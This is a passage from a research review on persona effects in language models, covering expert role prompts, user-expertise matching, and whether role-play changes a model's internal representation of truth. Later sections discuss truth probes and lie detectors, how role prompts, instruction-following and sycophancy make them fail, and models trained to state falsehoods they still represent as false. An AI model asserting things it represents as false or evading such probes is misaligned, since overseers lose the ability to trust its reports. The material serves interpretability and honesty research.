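Conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot suggest that models do not closely match their answers to the asker's knowledge. Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, had GPT-4-Turbo rate the expertise of the user and the assistant in 25,033 English conversations from June 2024, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It rated 63.9% of users as novices, but 77% of the assistant's contributions as proficient or expert. The assistant's level was above the user's in 80.1% of conversations.

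The researchers also had GPT-4-Turbo infer the user's level of expertise from the assistant's side of the conversation alone. This estimate was higher than the user's rated level in 57.4% of conversations and lower in 4.2%. So if the assistant misjudged users' expertise, it usually overestimated it.

This is evidence against strong imitation, but it does not rule out a weaker form. Experts and novices ask different questions, so a fair test would have both ask the same question. An answer can also sound expert and be wrong. The assistant is now more than two years old. Anthropic (2026) has since used Claude to rate the skills of users and the AI in conversations from November 2025, which might allow a similar check on a newer model.

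The Copilot data also suggest that training models on user approval need not push them towards simpler answers. Estimated satisfaction was generally higher when the assistant answered at a proficient or expert level, whatever the user's level, and it fell as the user's expertise exceeded the assistant's. However, users wrote more when the two levels were similar. These are correlations, and a language model estimated satisfaction from the conversations. But if raters have tastes similar to these users', training on their choices would favour expert answers for everyone.

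Researchers could distinguish the three mechanisms by separately varying the user's apparent expertise, the user's beliefs and the sensitivity of the question:

| Mechanism | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Imitation | Explanations change with the user's apparent expertise, in base models as well as assistants, while multiple-choice answers mostly stay the same |
| Approval | Wrong answers follow the user's beliefs, even when the user's apparent expertise stays the same, and become more common after RLHF |
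| Caution | Some users get more refusals and omissions on sensitive subjects, but no more false answers, and no difference appears on harmless questions |

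## Does telling a model it is an expert make it more accurate?

If the persona view is right, beginning a prompt with "You are a world-class physicist" should make a model more accurate. If models track only truth, or already answer as a competent speaker would, this should make little difference. AI companies have advised users as if the persona view were right. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's guide to Vertex AI recommends assigning the model a role, Anthropic's documentation has a template that casts it as an expert tax analyst, and OpenAI's developer materials suggest calling it a world-class Python developer.

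### The early case for role prompts

Three papers from 2023 reported that such prompts help, but they measured different things. In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write a detailed description of the ideal expert for each request and then answer as that expert. GPT-4 compared these answers with ordinary ones for 500 requests and rated the expert's answer better in 48.5% of cases and the ordinary answer better in 23%.

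Xu and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct. The expert answers were also 28% longer (138 words on average, against 108), and language models that act as judges tend to rate longer answers higher. The expert descriptions, which the model wrote itself, also supplied some of the content. When the request was to describe the structure of an atom, the description of the physicist mentioned protons, neutrons, electrons in shells and the strong nuclear force. The expert answer then included the strong nuclear force, which the ordinary answer had left out.

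In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023), Kong, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a role, such as an excellent maths teacher, followed by a reply in which the model accepted the role. They then tested it on 12 sets of reasoning problems. Accuracy rose on ten of the sets. It went from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a task of joining the last letters of several names.

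Kong and colleagues say the role gets the model to reason step by step. The three largest gains came on the three tasks where GPT-3.5 otherwise answered without showing its working. On two of those tasks, adding "Let's think step by step" worked better than the role. Not every role was an expert; in a task about coin flips, the model played the coin.

They also compared eight roles on two sets of arithmetic problems, with these accuracies in per cent:

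| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 75.3 |
| Maths teacher | 63.8 | 83.8 |
| Mathematician | 60.2 | 82.3 |
| Police officer | 59.8 | 82.3 |
| Farmer | 59.8 | 82.2 |
| Doctor | 56.3 | 74.4 |
| Writer | 55.5 | 82.0 |
| Careless student | 51.6 | 68.7 |
| Maths novice | 45.3 | 72.9 |

AQuA has 254 test questions, so the mathematician role got only one more right than the farmer role. If the model had inferred that the writer was reliable at mathematics, the gap should have been much larger. The teacher role did better, but Kong and colleagues had tried four wordings of it on AQuA and used the best score as their main result. Scores ranged from 57.1% for the plainest wording to 63.8% for the most elaborate. The two roles that suggest incompetence scored below the control condition on both sets, a pattern that recurs in later studies.

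The third paper comes closest to what the persona view predicts. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, tested Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Each prompt asked which answer the model would choose if it were a particular person. The model scored highest as an expert in the question's subject, lower as an expert in a neighbouring subject, and lower still as an expert in an unrelated field. But Salewski and colleagues compared these roles only with "student", "average student", "person" and "average person", not with a prompt that gave no role. The result could therefore mean that the right expert raises accuracy, that the wrong one lowers it, or both. The roles meant to be neutral may also have lowered the score, since "average student"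 mildly suggests ignorance.

### Tests against a control condition

The gains shrank when other researchers tried to reproduce them. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) tested expert roles on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, using 750 reasoning questions that the researchers had checked by hand for errors. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). With some 4,500 answers in each condition, the results are consistent with anything from a slight loss to a gain of two or three points, but not with gains as large as those Kong and colleagues reported on AQuA.

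"Let's think step by step" made no difference on average either. One possible explanation is that role prompts once helped mainly by getting models to write out their reasoning, which many newer models do without being asked. This can't be the whole explanation, because the phrase also failed to help GPT-3.5, which often answered briefly without it.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, ran the broadest test and later extended it to models from 2024. They wrote 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as mother or boss. They added each role to the prompt for 2,410 MMLU questions on 26 subjects and compared the answers with those given without a role. They tested nine models from four open families (FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5).

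No role made answers significantly more accurate than giving the model no role. In any given model, most roles had no significant effect, and some reduced accuracy, especially in Llama 3 70B. Qwen2.5 was insensitive to all 162 roles at both 7 and 72 billion parameters. The main analysis pooled more than 14,000 control answers from six models, so it should have detected any role that raised accuracy by much more than one percentage point on average.

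Models were slightly more accurate when their assigned role matched the subject than when it didn't. For instance, a model told it was a lawyer was more likely to answer a law question correctly than one told it was a doctor. The average advantage of a matched role was 0.4 percentage points, which is statistically significant but too small to matter to a user. Salewski and colleagues found the same ordering. Because this compares roles only with one another, it does not show that a matched role is better than no role.

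Zheng and colleagues also varied whether the role described the model or its listener. Prompts that began "You are talking to a" did slightly but significantly better than those that began "You are a". Neither wording reliably beat the control condition, so naming a listener most likely does less harm than assigning the model an identity. Most of the 162 roles have no special competence in exam subjects, and a model told that it is someone's cousin may answer as a cousin would.

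MMLU questions are fairly easy for recent models, which leaves less room for improvement, so Basil and colleagues chose harder ones. They used all 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level test in biology, physics and chemistry, and 300 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro in engineering, law and chemistry. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, asking each model every question 25 times with each prompt. Apart from the control, the prompts told the model it was an expert in one of eight fields, or a layperson, a young child or a toddler.

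On GPQA Diamond, no expert role significantly improved any model, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert role, and Basil and colleagues counted nine significant losses. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception, improving under all five expert roles tested on MMLU-Pro, by 8.9 percentage points for the engineering expert (95% interval 3.3 to 14.8). The layperson and toddler roles made it less accurate. So one model in six behaved much as the persona view predicts. However, its five gains share a single baseline, so they are not independent evidence, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not show them.

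The roles with little knowledge lowered accuracy more consistently. All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, and Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the toddler role lowered accuracy in four of the six models. o4-mini reasons before it answers, so reasoning does not make a model immune to this effect. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.8 points higher on GPQA Diamond when given the role of a young child who sometimes mixes things up. No theory of implied authors predicts that, and one or two strange results are to be expected among so many comparisons.

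The study could have missed a real benefit for two reasons. First, every prompt, including the control, came with the system instruction "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." Basil and colleagues were therefore testing whether "world-class expert" adds anything to "very intelligent", and the baseline may already have included some of the benefit. Second, the results are less precise than the thousands of runs suggest. Asking a question 25 times reduces the randomness in the answers to that question, but there are still only 198 or 300 questions. The interval for Gemini 2.0 Flash extends almost six points either way, so the study could easily have missed a true gain of two or three points in a single model.

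Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that when language models first came out, people assumed personas would help, "but it matters less today". He may be right, but the study included no models from 2023 for comparison.

### Why the best role looks better than it is

Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy rose significantly when they chose, for each question, whichever of the 162 roles happened to produce the right answer. They present this as an upper limit, and it is not evidence that the right role exists for every question.

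Suppose that a model answers a question correctly with probability p, whatever its role, and that its answers under different roles are independent. The probability that at least one of k roles produces the correct answer is

P(at least one correct) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k answers are wrong, and it shrinks quickly as k grows:

| | 1 role | 2 roles | 4 roles | 10 roles |
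|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing among four options (p = 0.25) | 25% | 44% | 68% | 94% |
| Coin toss (p = 0.5) | 50% | 75% | 94% | 99.9% |

A model that guessed at random on four-option questions would score 94% if someone with the answer key could pick the best of ten roles for each question, even if the roles were irrelevant to the questions.

A real model's answers under different roles are correlated, because it gets many questions right or wrong whatever the role. In a more realistic example, a model might always answer 70 questions in 100 correctly, always miss 20, and have an even chance of getting each of the other 10 right. Its accuracy under any one role is 75% on average. Picking the best of ten roles for each question raises that to about 80%, and picking the worst lowers it to about 70%, even though the roles have no effect.

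If certain roles really make a model more accurate on certain questions, it should be possible to choose those roles without knowing the answers. Zheng and colleagues tested this by holding out a fifth of the questions and using the rest to learn which roles to choose. They tried the role that had done best overall, the best role in the question's subject, the role most similar to the question, and classifiers trained to predict a suitable role. Most of these methods were only marginally better than choosing at random, and for Qwen they were worse. One would expect this if the differences between roles on a given question were mostly noise. Another control would be to ask each question 162 times without a role, with small meaningless changes of wording, and take the best answer. If this did as well as taking the best answer across roles, the roles would be adding only variety.

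Basil and colleagues also saw large effects on individual questions, some positive and some negative, and suggest that users try several prompts for their own tasks. This is reasonable if users then check the best one on new questions.

Picking the best-scoring role for a whole test is less misleading than picking one for each question, but it still inflates the result. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 44 percentage points from expert roles in 20 models, including GPT-4.1 and many small open models. For each model and test, it shows only the role and the position in the prompt that worked best. For each of the 15 open models, the researchers tried two roles from a fixed list in three positions, then compared the best of these six attempts with two prompts that had no role.

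Khan and colleagues report that their method beat the better of the two baselines in about two thirds of cases. If roles made no difference, and each of the eight scores were equally likely to be the highest, one of the six role prompts would win 75% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the OpenAI models had different numbers of attempts and a second version of the method let each model name its own role, but a win rate of two thirds is still not evidence of a benefit.

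Gemma 3 12B scored 23.2% on AQuA without a role and 67.3% with one, but this 44-point gain probably came from a change in how the responses were laid out, which helped the scoring program find the right letter. The program took the first piece of text that looked like an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E. Without a role, the model scored close to the 20% expected from random guessing on these five-option questions, yet it solved about 85% of the word problems in GSM8K.

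A smaller experiment by Khan and colleagues is more informative. In six models and on three tests, they replaced "expert" in the winning prompt with "amateur", or deleted the word. Both versions scored lower than the original, but this is weak evidence that "expert" helps, because almost any change to a prompt chosen for its high score should make it look worse. Comparing the two new versions with each other is fairer, since neither was chosen for its score. The "amateur" version did worse than the one with no adjective in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Many of the differences are tiny, and the researchers ran no significance tests, but the consistency of the results supports the finding by Basil and colleagues that cues of ignorance reduce accuracy.

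### Losses that may not be losses of knowledge

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, go further and argue that expert roles make models worse at recalling facts. In their main example, a model's MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short expert description and to 66.3% with a long one. They then compared five small models under their usual system prompt, under an expert role matched to the subject, and under an average of 12 roles that included a critic and a safety monitor. The MMLU accuracies, in per cent, were:

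| Model | No role | Matched expert | Average of 12 roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

Every model did worse with a role. The losses for Llama 3.1 8B and R1-Qwen 7B were very large, and it is hard to believe that calling a model an expert makes it lose a third of its knowledge. Llama's score on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. Guessing would give about 25%, so Llama was probably giving answers in a form that the scoring program could not read. Llama also lost 4.4 points when the researchers removed its default system prompt without replacing it, so part of the loss may come from changing the usual setup, whatever the new text contains.

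The smaller losses could be real. Zheng and colleagues found no effect of any role on Qwen2.5 7B, while Hu and colleagues found a loss of 2.7 points in the same model. Role length may explain the difference, since Zheng and colleagues used only a few words per role and Hu and colleagues saw more damage from longer descriptions. In most of the models, the matched expert role also did no better or only slightly better than an arbitrary one, so the losses seem to have little to do with expertise.

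Hu and colleagues attribute the losses to when a model learned each ability. They argue that roles interfere with knowledge from pretraining but strengthen habits from post-training, such as following a format. Their evidence comes from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions in eight categories, where another language model scores the answers out of ten. Expert roles raised scores for extracting information (by 0.65), science and engineering (0.60) and reasoning (0.40), and also for writing and role-play. They lowered scores for coding (by 0.65), the humanities (0.20) and mathematics (0.10).

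These differences are weak evidence for the theory. MT-Bench has ten questions per category, so one bad answer can change the average a lot. In one example from Hu and colleagues, a model's score on a question about dice fell from 9 to 1.5 when it played a mathematician, which alone could lower the category average by up to 0.75 points. In Mistral 7B, matched experts lowered the scores in all eight categories. The theory also has to treat mathematics as a matter of pretraining and reasoning as a matter of format, a division that fits the results better than it fits the nature of the tasks.

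Refusals can also look like errors. When Basil and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash expertise in the wrong field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 trials per question, usually citing a lack of relevant knowledge. If a model that would otherwise be right 60% of the time refused this often at random, and each refusal scored zero, its measured accuracy would fall to 35% with no change in its knowledge. Conversely, GPT-3's truthfulness score rose when it answered in a careful expert's voice, largely because it made definite claims less often.

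Sometimes the aim of assigning a role is to make a model refuse. Hu and colleagues also gave models the role of a safety monitor, which raised the share of attacks they refused from 53.2% to 70.9% on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. This may be useful, but it only changes how willing the models are to answer and has no bearing on whether their answers are correct.

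### Sounding like an expert

Multiple-choice tests don't measure most of what people want from an expert, such as knowing which details matter. Studies of longer answers find clearer effects of role prompts, mainly on depth and style. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 open questions to GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the answers out of five, without showing it which prompt had produced each one. With a simple expert role, such as "You are an expert economist", the average score for accuracy stayed at 4.05. Depth rose from 3.64 to 3.82, and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.72.

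Longer role descriptions, which a search program picked from a collection of 38, increased depth further and reduced clarity more, while accuracy scores fell slightly. The best of these methods scored a little higher overall than the control condition on requests for advice, but the control condition scored highest on requests for an explanation. A reader who judges an answer by its caveats and technical vocabulary could easily conclude that the role had made it more accurate.

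The most recent evidence comes from Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, who tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four sizes of Qwen3.5. They started from real conversations in which a user had assigned the model a role and a task, and rewrote each request with and without the role. Another model then played the user for several more turns. A language model marked the answers against a checklist that was the same for both versions. A program checked whether the answers obeyed explicit instructions that the researchers had added, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. For five of the models, the changes with a role, in percentage points of each scale, were:

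| Model | Correctness | Expert depth | Avoiding unsupported specifics | Obeying explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +7.7 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1.6 | +10.5 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +9.1 | +19.3 | −0.7 | −28.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.5 | +1.0 | −0.8 | −30.1 |

The correctness column is the best recent evidence in favour of role prompts. All four Qwen3.5 models gained between 6 and 9 points, and GPT-5.4 gained 4.5. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost about 4.5, and the marks do not isolate factual accuracy, because an answer that covers more points can satisfy more checklist items. Ji and colleagues report that the gains in depth remain after they allow for length, but do not make the same claim for correctness. The conversations also diverged after the first turn, because the simulated user responded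 to the model's answers.

A role can also improve an answer by clarifying the request. Someone who asks a model to give treatment guidelines as a cardiologist probably wants doses and thresholds, and the word "cardiologist" conveys this just as an instruction to include them would. This benefit doesn't require the model to infer that the writer is reliable.

Ji and colleagues also warn that roles lead models to invent specific details, such as references. In one example, a model playing a cardiologist cited a source that does not exist. The average effect was small, however, and two of the eight models improved slightly. Instruction-following declined far more, and it declined in every model. This may also have lowered accuracy scores in the other experiments, because a model that stops following a required format can lose marks without getting any facts wrong.

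No published study seems to have tested expert roles on factual questions with the strongest assistants of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The newest models in the best-controlled multiple-choice studies are from 2025.

### What the missing gains mean for the persona view

In the mixture formula, an expert role raises accuracy only if it shifts weight towards more reliable writers, those writers would answer differently from the rest, and the model can produce their answer. The second condition surely holds for GPQA Diamond, where people with doctorates in the relevant field get 65% of the questions right, while skilled people from other fields get 34%, even with unlimited use of the web. The third holds at least in part. Meincke remarks that a model asked the same hard question 25 or 30 times may give the right answer only a few times. An expert role could in principle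 have made those right answers more frequent.

The first condition is therefore the most likely to fail. In these assistants, the sentence "You are a world-class expert" does little to shift the model toward expert writing, perhaps because post-training has already done so. The sentence may also be poor evidence of expertise. Physicists rarely call themselves world-class before solving a problem, and in web text the phrase probably appears more often in advertisements and prompting guides than before correct solutions.

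The results therefore count against a simple version of the persona view, in which telling a model it is an expert is enough to make it answer like one. None of the experiments varied style, vocabulary or earlier mistakes, so they provide little evidence about whether models infer reliability from those cues. They also didn't test base models. The results can't rule out a gain of half a point, which is roughly what we might expect from an assistant that already answers competently by default.

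Giving a model an ignorant role can lower its accuracy even when the prompt contains no falsehood. The toddler prompt mentions a false belief, that the moon is made of cheese. But the layperson prompt reads only "You are a layperson with no special training in this subject", and it still lowered the accuracy of o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. This is a problem for the view that models track only the truth of nearby statements.

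That harm does not establish the persona view either, because a model that answers badly as a layperson may just be following the instruction. The pattern of wrong answers would help to distinguish the explanations. A model answering from a layperson's beliefs should choose the wrong options that laypeople find tempting, whereas a model distracted by the odd instruction should spread its errors more evenly. Basil and colleagues report how often the models were wrong, but not which wrong answers they chose.

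## Does a model's internal sense of truth change when it speaks in a role?

A model that gets a question wrong in the role of a layperson may still represent the right answer internally. If the role changes only what the model writes, a probe on its activations could flag the error and perhaps help to recover the right answer. But if the role also changes what the model represents as true, the probe would rate the wrong answer as true. The difference matters most when only the wording of a question implies a role, because developers then have no role prompt to remove. Joshi and colleagues found both the right and wrong answers in the activations of a small arithmetic network, but this is weak evidence about large models trained on real text.

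### Fifteen people with outdated beliefs

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B in the roles of 15 people from the past. Ten were real, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each person, a language model wrote 240 false statements, 120 that the person would probably have believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Because all the statements are false, any difference in how a role affects the two sets should come from the person's beliefs, not from whether the statements are true.

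One of Darwin's statements is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". Physicists of his time thought light needed such a medium, but later physicists abandoned the idea. The researchers first gave the model a description of Darwin that covered his era, his manner and the limits of his knowledge (no DNA, for example). They then placed the statement in the user's turn and recorded the activations at its last token. A linear probe, trained on 1,600 plain true and false statements, turned the activations into a score, which was higher for statements that look true. If the model had come to represent the aether as real, the score should have risen towards those of true statements.

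In a separate test of the model's behaviour, the researchers wrote the claim into its previous reply, in Darwin's voice, and had the user respond, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another language model judged whether the next reply maintained the claim.

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained roles into the models. Persona fine-tuning trains the model on 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in character. Character training starts from a written account of the person's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit this account, then trains the model on descriptions of itself written in character. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on narrow harmful data. The main examples were models trained on bad medical advice.

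When asked who it was, Llama answered as the assigned person 100% of the time after prompting and 98.4% of the time after persona fine-tuning.

### Two measures that are easy to confuse

The first measure compares the two kinds of falsehood:

gap = (change in score for falsehoods the person believed) − (change in score for falsehoods the person rejected)

On Llama, the gap was +0.86 for prompting and +0.93 for persona fine-tuning, and it was positive for all 15 people. But the gap can be positive even when neither kind of falsehood moves towards "true". In one layer of the prompted model, the score fell by 0.91 for falsehoods people believed, such as the claim about the aether, and by 1.88 for those they rejected, which gave a gap of +0.97.

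The second measure asks how far the believed falsehoods moved towards the truth. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one at 1. They report these shifts, along with the results of the behavioural tests on Llama:

| Training | Shift towards "true", Llama | Shift towards "true", Qwen | Stood by false claims when challenged | Reasoned from them later |
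|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | +0.04 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | +0.089 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | +0.15 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning moved falsehoods the person would have believed only a twentieth of the way from false to true in the model's internal sense of truth. The model usually backed down from these falsehoods when challenged, often while still speaking as the character. It did not back down every time it was challenged, since it stood by 65% of the true statements that the person would have accepted. The model seems to have learned to talk like Darwin without adopting his beliefs about physics.

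Character training went further. The character-trained Llama also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

The +0.28 shift for emergent misalignment covers denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. Llama's shift was +0.16 for conspiracy theories but only +0.01 for basic facts such as capital cities, so its ordinary knowledge stayed largely intact. Yet the misaligned models also often maintained false statements about basic facts. The 56% therefore reflects a general tendency not to retract statements, as well as any change in what the model represents as true.

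The figure for character training is the least reliable in the table. It comes from layer 30 of Llama, where the original probe could not distinguish true statements from false ones once they were in chat format. The category scores behind the +0.97 gap come from the same layer, and the scores for simple facts that any era would accept fell even further than those for the falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues also describe the +0.124 as a shift towards "true" in one place and as a gap between the two kinds of falsehood in another.

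Layer 56 gives better evidence, because the probe worked well there in chat format. On the rescaled measure, the gap at that layer was +0.20 for character training and less than 0.04 for persona fine-tuning. The two methods therefore still differ, but the size of the difference is uncertain because it depends on the probe used. These figures come from probes retrained on each modified model. The original model's probe gives a gap of +0.04 for character training, or +0.39 when recalibrated on the modified model.

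### What the probe might be reading instead

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model represents it as true. A prompt about a Victorian naturalist makes a sentence about the aether more likely, so the probe could show a gap even if the model's beliefs did not change.

Two of their checks weaken this objection. When the model had no role, the two kinds of falsehood had similar average scores (−1.10 for those the person believed and −0.97 for those the person rejected), well below the +0.41 for truths the person knew. Discarded theories surely appear in print more often than invented falsehoods, so a probe that mainly measured how common a claim is should have scored the two kinds differently. A second probe distinguished them with 95% accuracy, but its direction was almost completely unrelated to the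 truth direction. The model appears to represent what Darwin would believe separately from what is true.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran a tougher test. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B one-line roles such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and collected the false answers the models wrote. They used only questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants. They then put the correct and false answers to each question under the same role prompt, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting the role, and checked whether the probe ranked the correct answer higher.

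They also built tests in which the true answer was the less likely one, contradicted a character's stated belief, or broke an instruction. In the last of these, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to compare "(13)" with "[11]". The scores for Llama, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, were:

| Test | Plain truth probe | Probe by von Klinski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
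| Both answers under the same role | 0.607 | 0.976 |
| True answer is unlikely | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| True answer contradicts the character's belief | 0.621 | 1.000 |
| True answer breaks an instruction | 0.070 | 1.000 |

The plain probe resembles the one Sturgeon and colleagues used, though the two differ in training data and layer. On Llama, the plain probe responded far more to compliance than to correct arithmetic, ranking the wrong but compliant answer above the right one in 93% of comparisons. This, rather than likelihood, was its main weakness.

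This could also explain the gap on Llama. A model told to be Darwin is supposed to give Darwin's opinions, so a statement about the aether follows the instruction better than a falsehood he would have rejected. If following the instruction raises the scores of falsehoods the character believed, the true shift is even smaller than measured, which would strengthen the conclusion that playing a role changes little inside the model. But a probe whose scores depend on compliance as well as truth could also miss a real change.

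Von Klinski and colleagues also object that Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's turn, so the models might never have made those statements themselves. Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statements into the model's turn made little difference.

Von Klinski and colleagues built a better probe by adding training examples in which the prompt forced a wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the correct answer was yes. When both answers were given under the same role, this probe scored between 0.90 and 0.99 on the three models. On Llama, it scored perfectly for the conspiracy theorist and 0.992 for the flat-earther. Its lowest score was 0.892, for a wizard from the Harry Potter books, perhaps because facts about a richly described fictional world are harder to separate from facts about the real one. This is the best evidence so far that a model playing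 a misinformed character still represents what it would say as an ordinary assistant.

### One truth direction or many

A probe can also fail because it has learned only one kind of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B with definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 when the model was told to pretend to be dishonest or changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Training one probe on all the datasets restored high scores, so a shared direction exists, but a probe trained on plain facts doesn't find it.

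Post-training widened this separation. Probes trained on facts, logic, fiction and definitions scored 0.74 at detecting sycophantic answers in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. A developer who relied on such a probe could therefore miss some errors that depend on who is asking.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model recalls facts, and that they fail when it has to compute and store intermediate results. Findings about the aether may therefore not apply to a layperson's mistakes in physics calculations.

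Some probes may only follow the answer a model has settled on. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a truthfulness probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and left it unchanged as the user replied. The probe's reading then moved with the answer the model kept. Such a probe would help little with a model that sticks to a wrong answer.

Personas might help to build better probes. Mahadik and Skapars found that their honest and deceptive characters separated along one direction. They also trained probes on each response's position along the three main directions of variation among such characters, instead of on the full activations. For most pairs of datasets, this improved performance on data the probe had not trained on, although it sometimes reduced performance on the original dataset.

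Someone who sincerely believes a myth could still look honest in these coordinates, so the probe by von Klinski and colleagues is more relevant when the implied author is mistaken rather than dishonest.

### When the representation does change

Long conversations seem to have a stronger effect than one-line roles. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* describes replayed role-plays that reversed Gemma 3 27B's representation of the relevant facts. In one of them, a model gradually endorsed the spiritual power of chakras. Gemma answered 78% of the questions about this topic correctly at the start and none afterwards. Its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

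The reversal appeared in a probe that the researchers had trained to withstand a prompt asking for the opposite of every answer, so a simple confusion between truth and compliance does not explain the reversal. Von Klinski and colleagues tested the same Gemma model with a one-line role as a "Quantum Manifestation Life Coach", and their probe still scored 0.843 with both answers under the role. The probes and questions differ, but the comparison suggests that a New Age subject alone is not enough to reverse the representation.

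The change may still be part of the role. When the researchers replayed an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, Gemma's readings switched with each speaker. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed them. If the representation changes with the speaker, the model probably still has the fact, but a probe can't easily recover it while that speaker is talking.

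Training a model to state a falsehood can change what it internally represents as true, or change only what it says. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3.6-27B false versions of 12 facts in two ways. One set of training answers came from a model instructed to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent account of a world in which the false version was true. Qwen learned to state the falsehoods from either set. It mostly represented them as true after training on the second set, but more often still represented the original facts as true after training on the first.

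Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that models that kept more of the true fact also gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 across the 12 facts after the first kind of training. Misalignment was therefore greatest where a model stated something it still represented as false, which complicates the suggestion by Sturgeon and colleagues that emergent misalignment gives a model a different worldview. The two accounts could both be right, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues probed the facts they had trained on, while Sturgeon and colleagues probed subjects far from medicine.

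Sturgeon and colleagues also report that emergent misalignment rotates the truth direction, while persona fine-tuning leaves it stable. At layer 56 of Llama, the similarity between the old and new directions was 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.82 after persona fine-tuning, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. But it was only 0.40 after character training, so rotation is not specific to misalignment. Rotation does not make the old direction useless, either. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%, and that steering with an honesty direction taken from the original model raised it to 79.4%. The researchers conclude that the direction had not rotated, but a partial rotation would also leave enough overlap for the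 steering to work.

### Recovering the answer behind a typical writer's mistake

When a model makes a typical writer's mistake because of a short prompt or light fine-tuning, it probably still represents the correct answer, if it knew it in the first place. A suitable probe can then rank the correct answer above the mistake, but only if it is given both to score. Multiple-choice questions are one way to supply them. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained Qwen on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, it wrote wrong answers to new questions but still gave the correct options higher probabilities in multiple-choice tests.

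Recovery is less certain after a long conversation in which the model has argued for the mistake, or after training that describes a consistent world in which the mistake is true. Recovery may also be harder for larger models. In the Gemma 3 family, conversations changed the representations of the 27-billion-parameter model most, those of the 12-billion model somewhat less, and those of the 4-billion model very little. None of these studies probed a frontier assistant.

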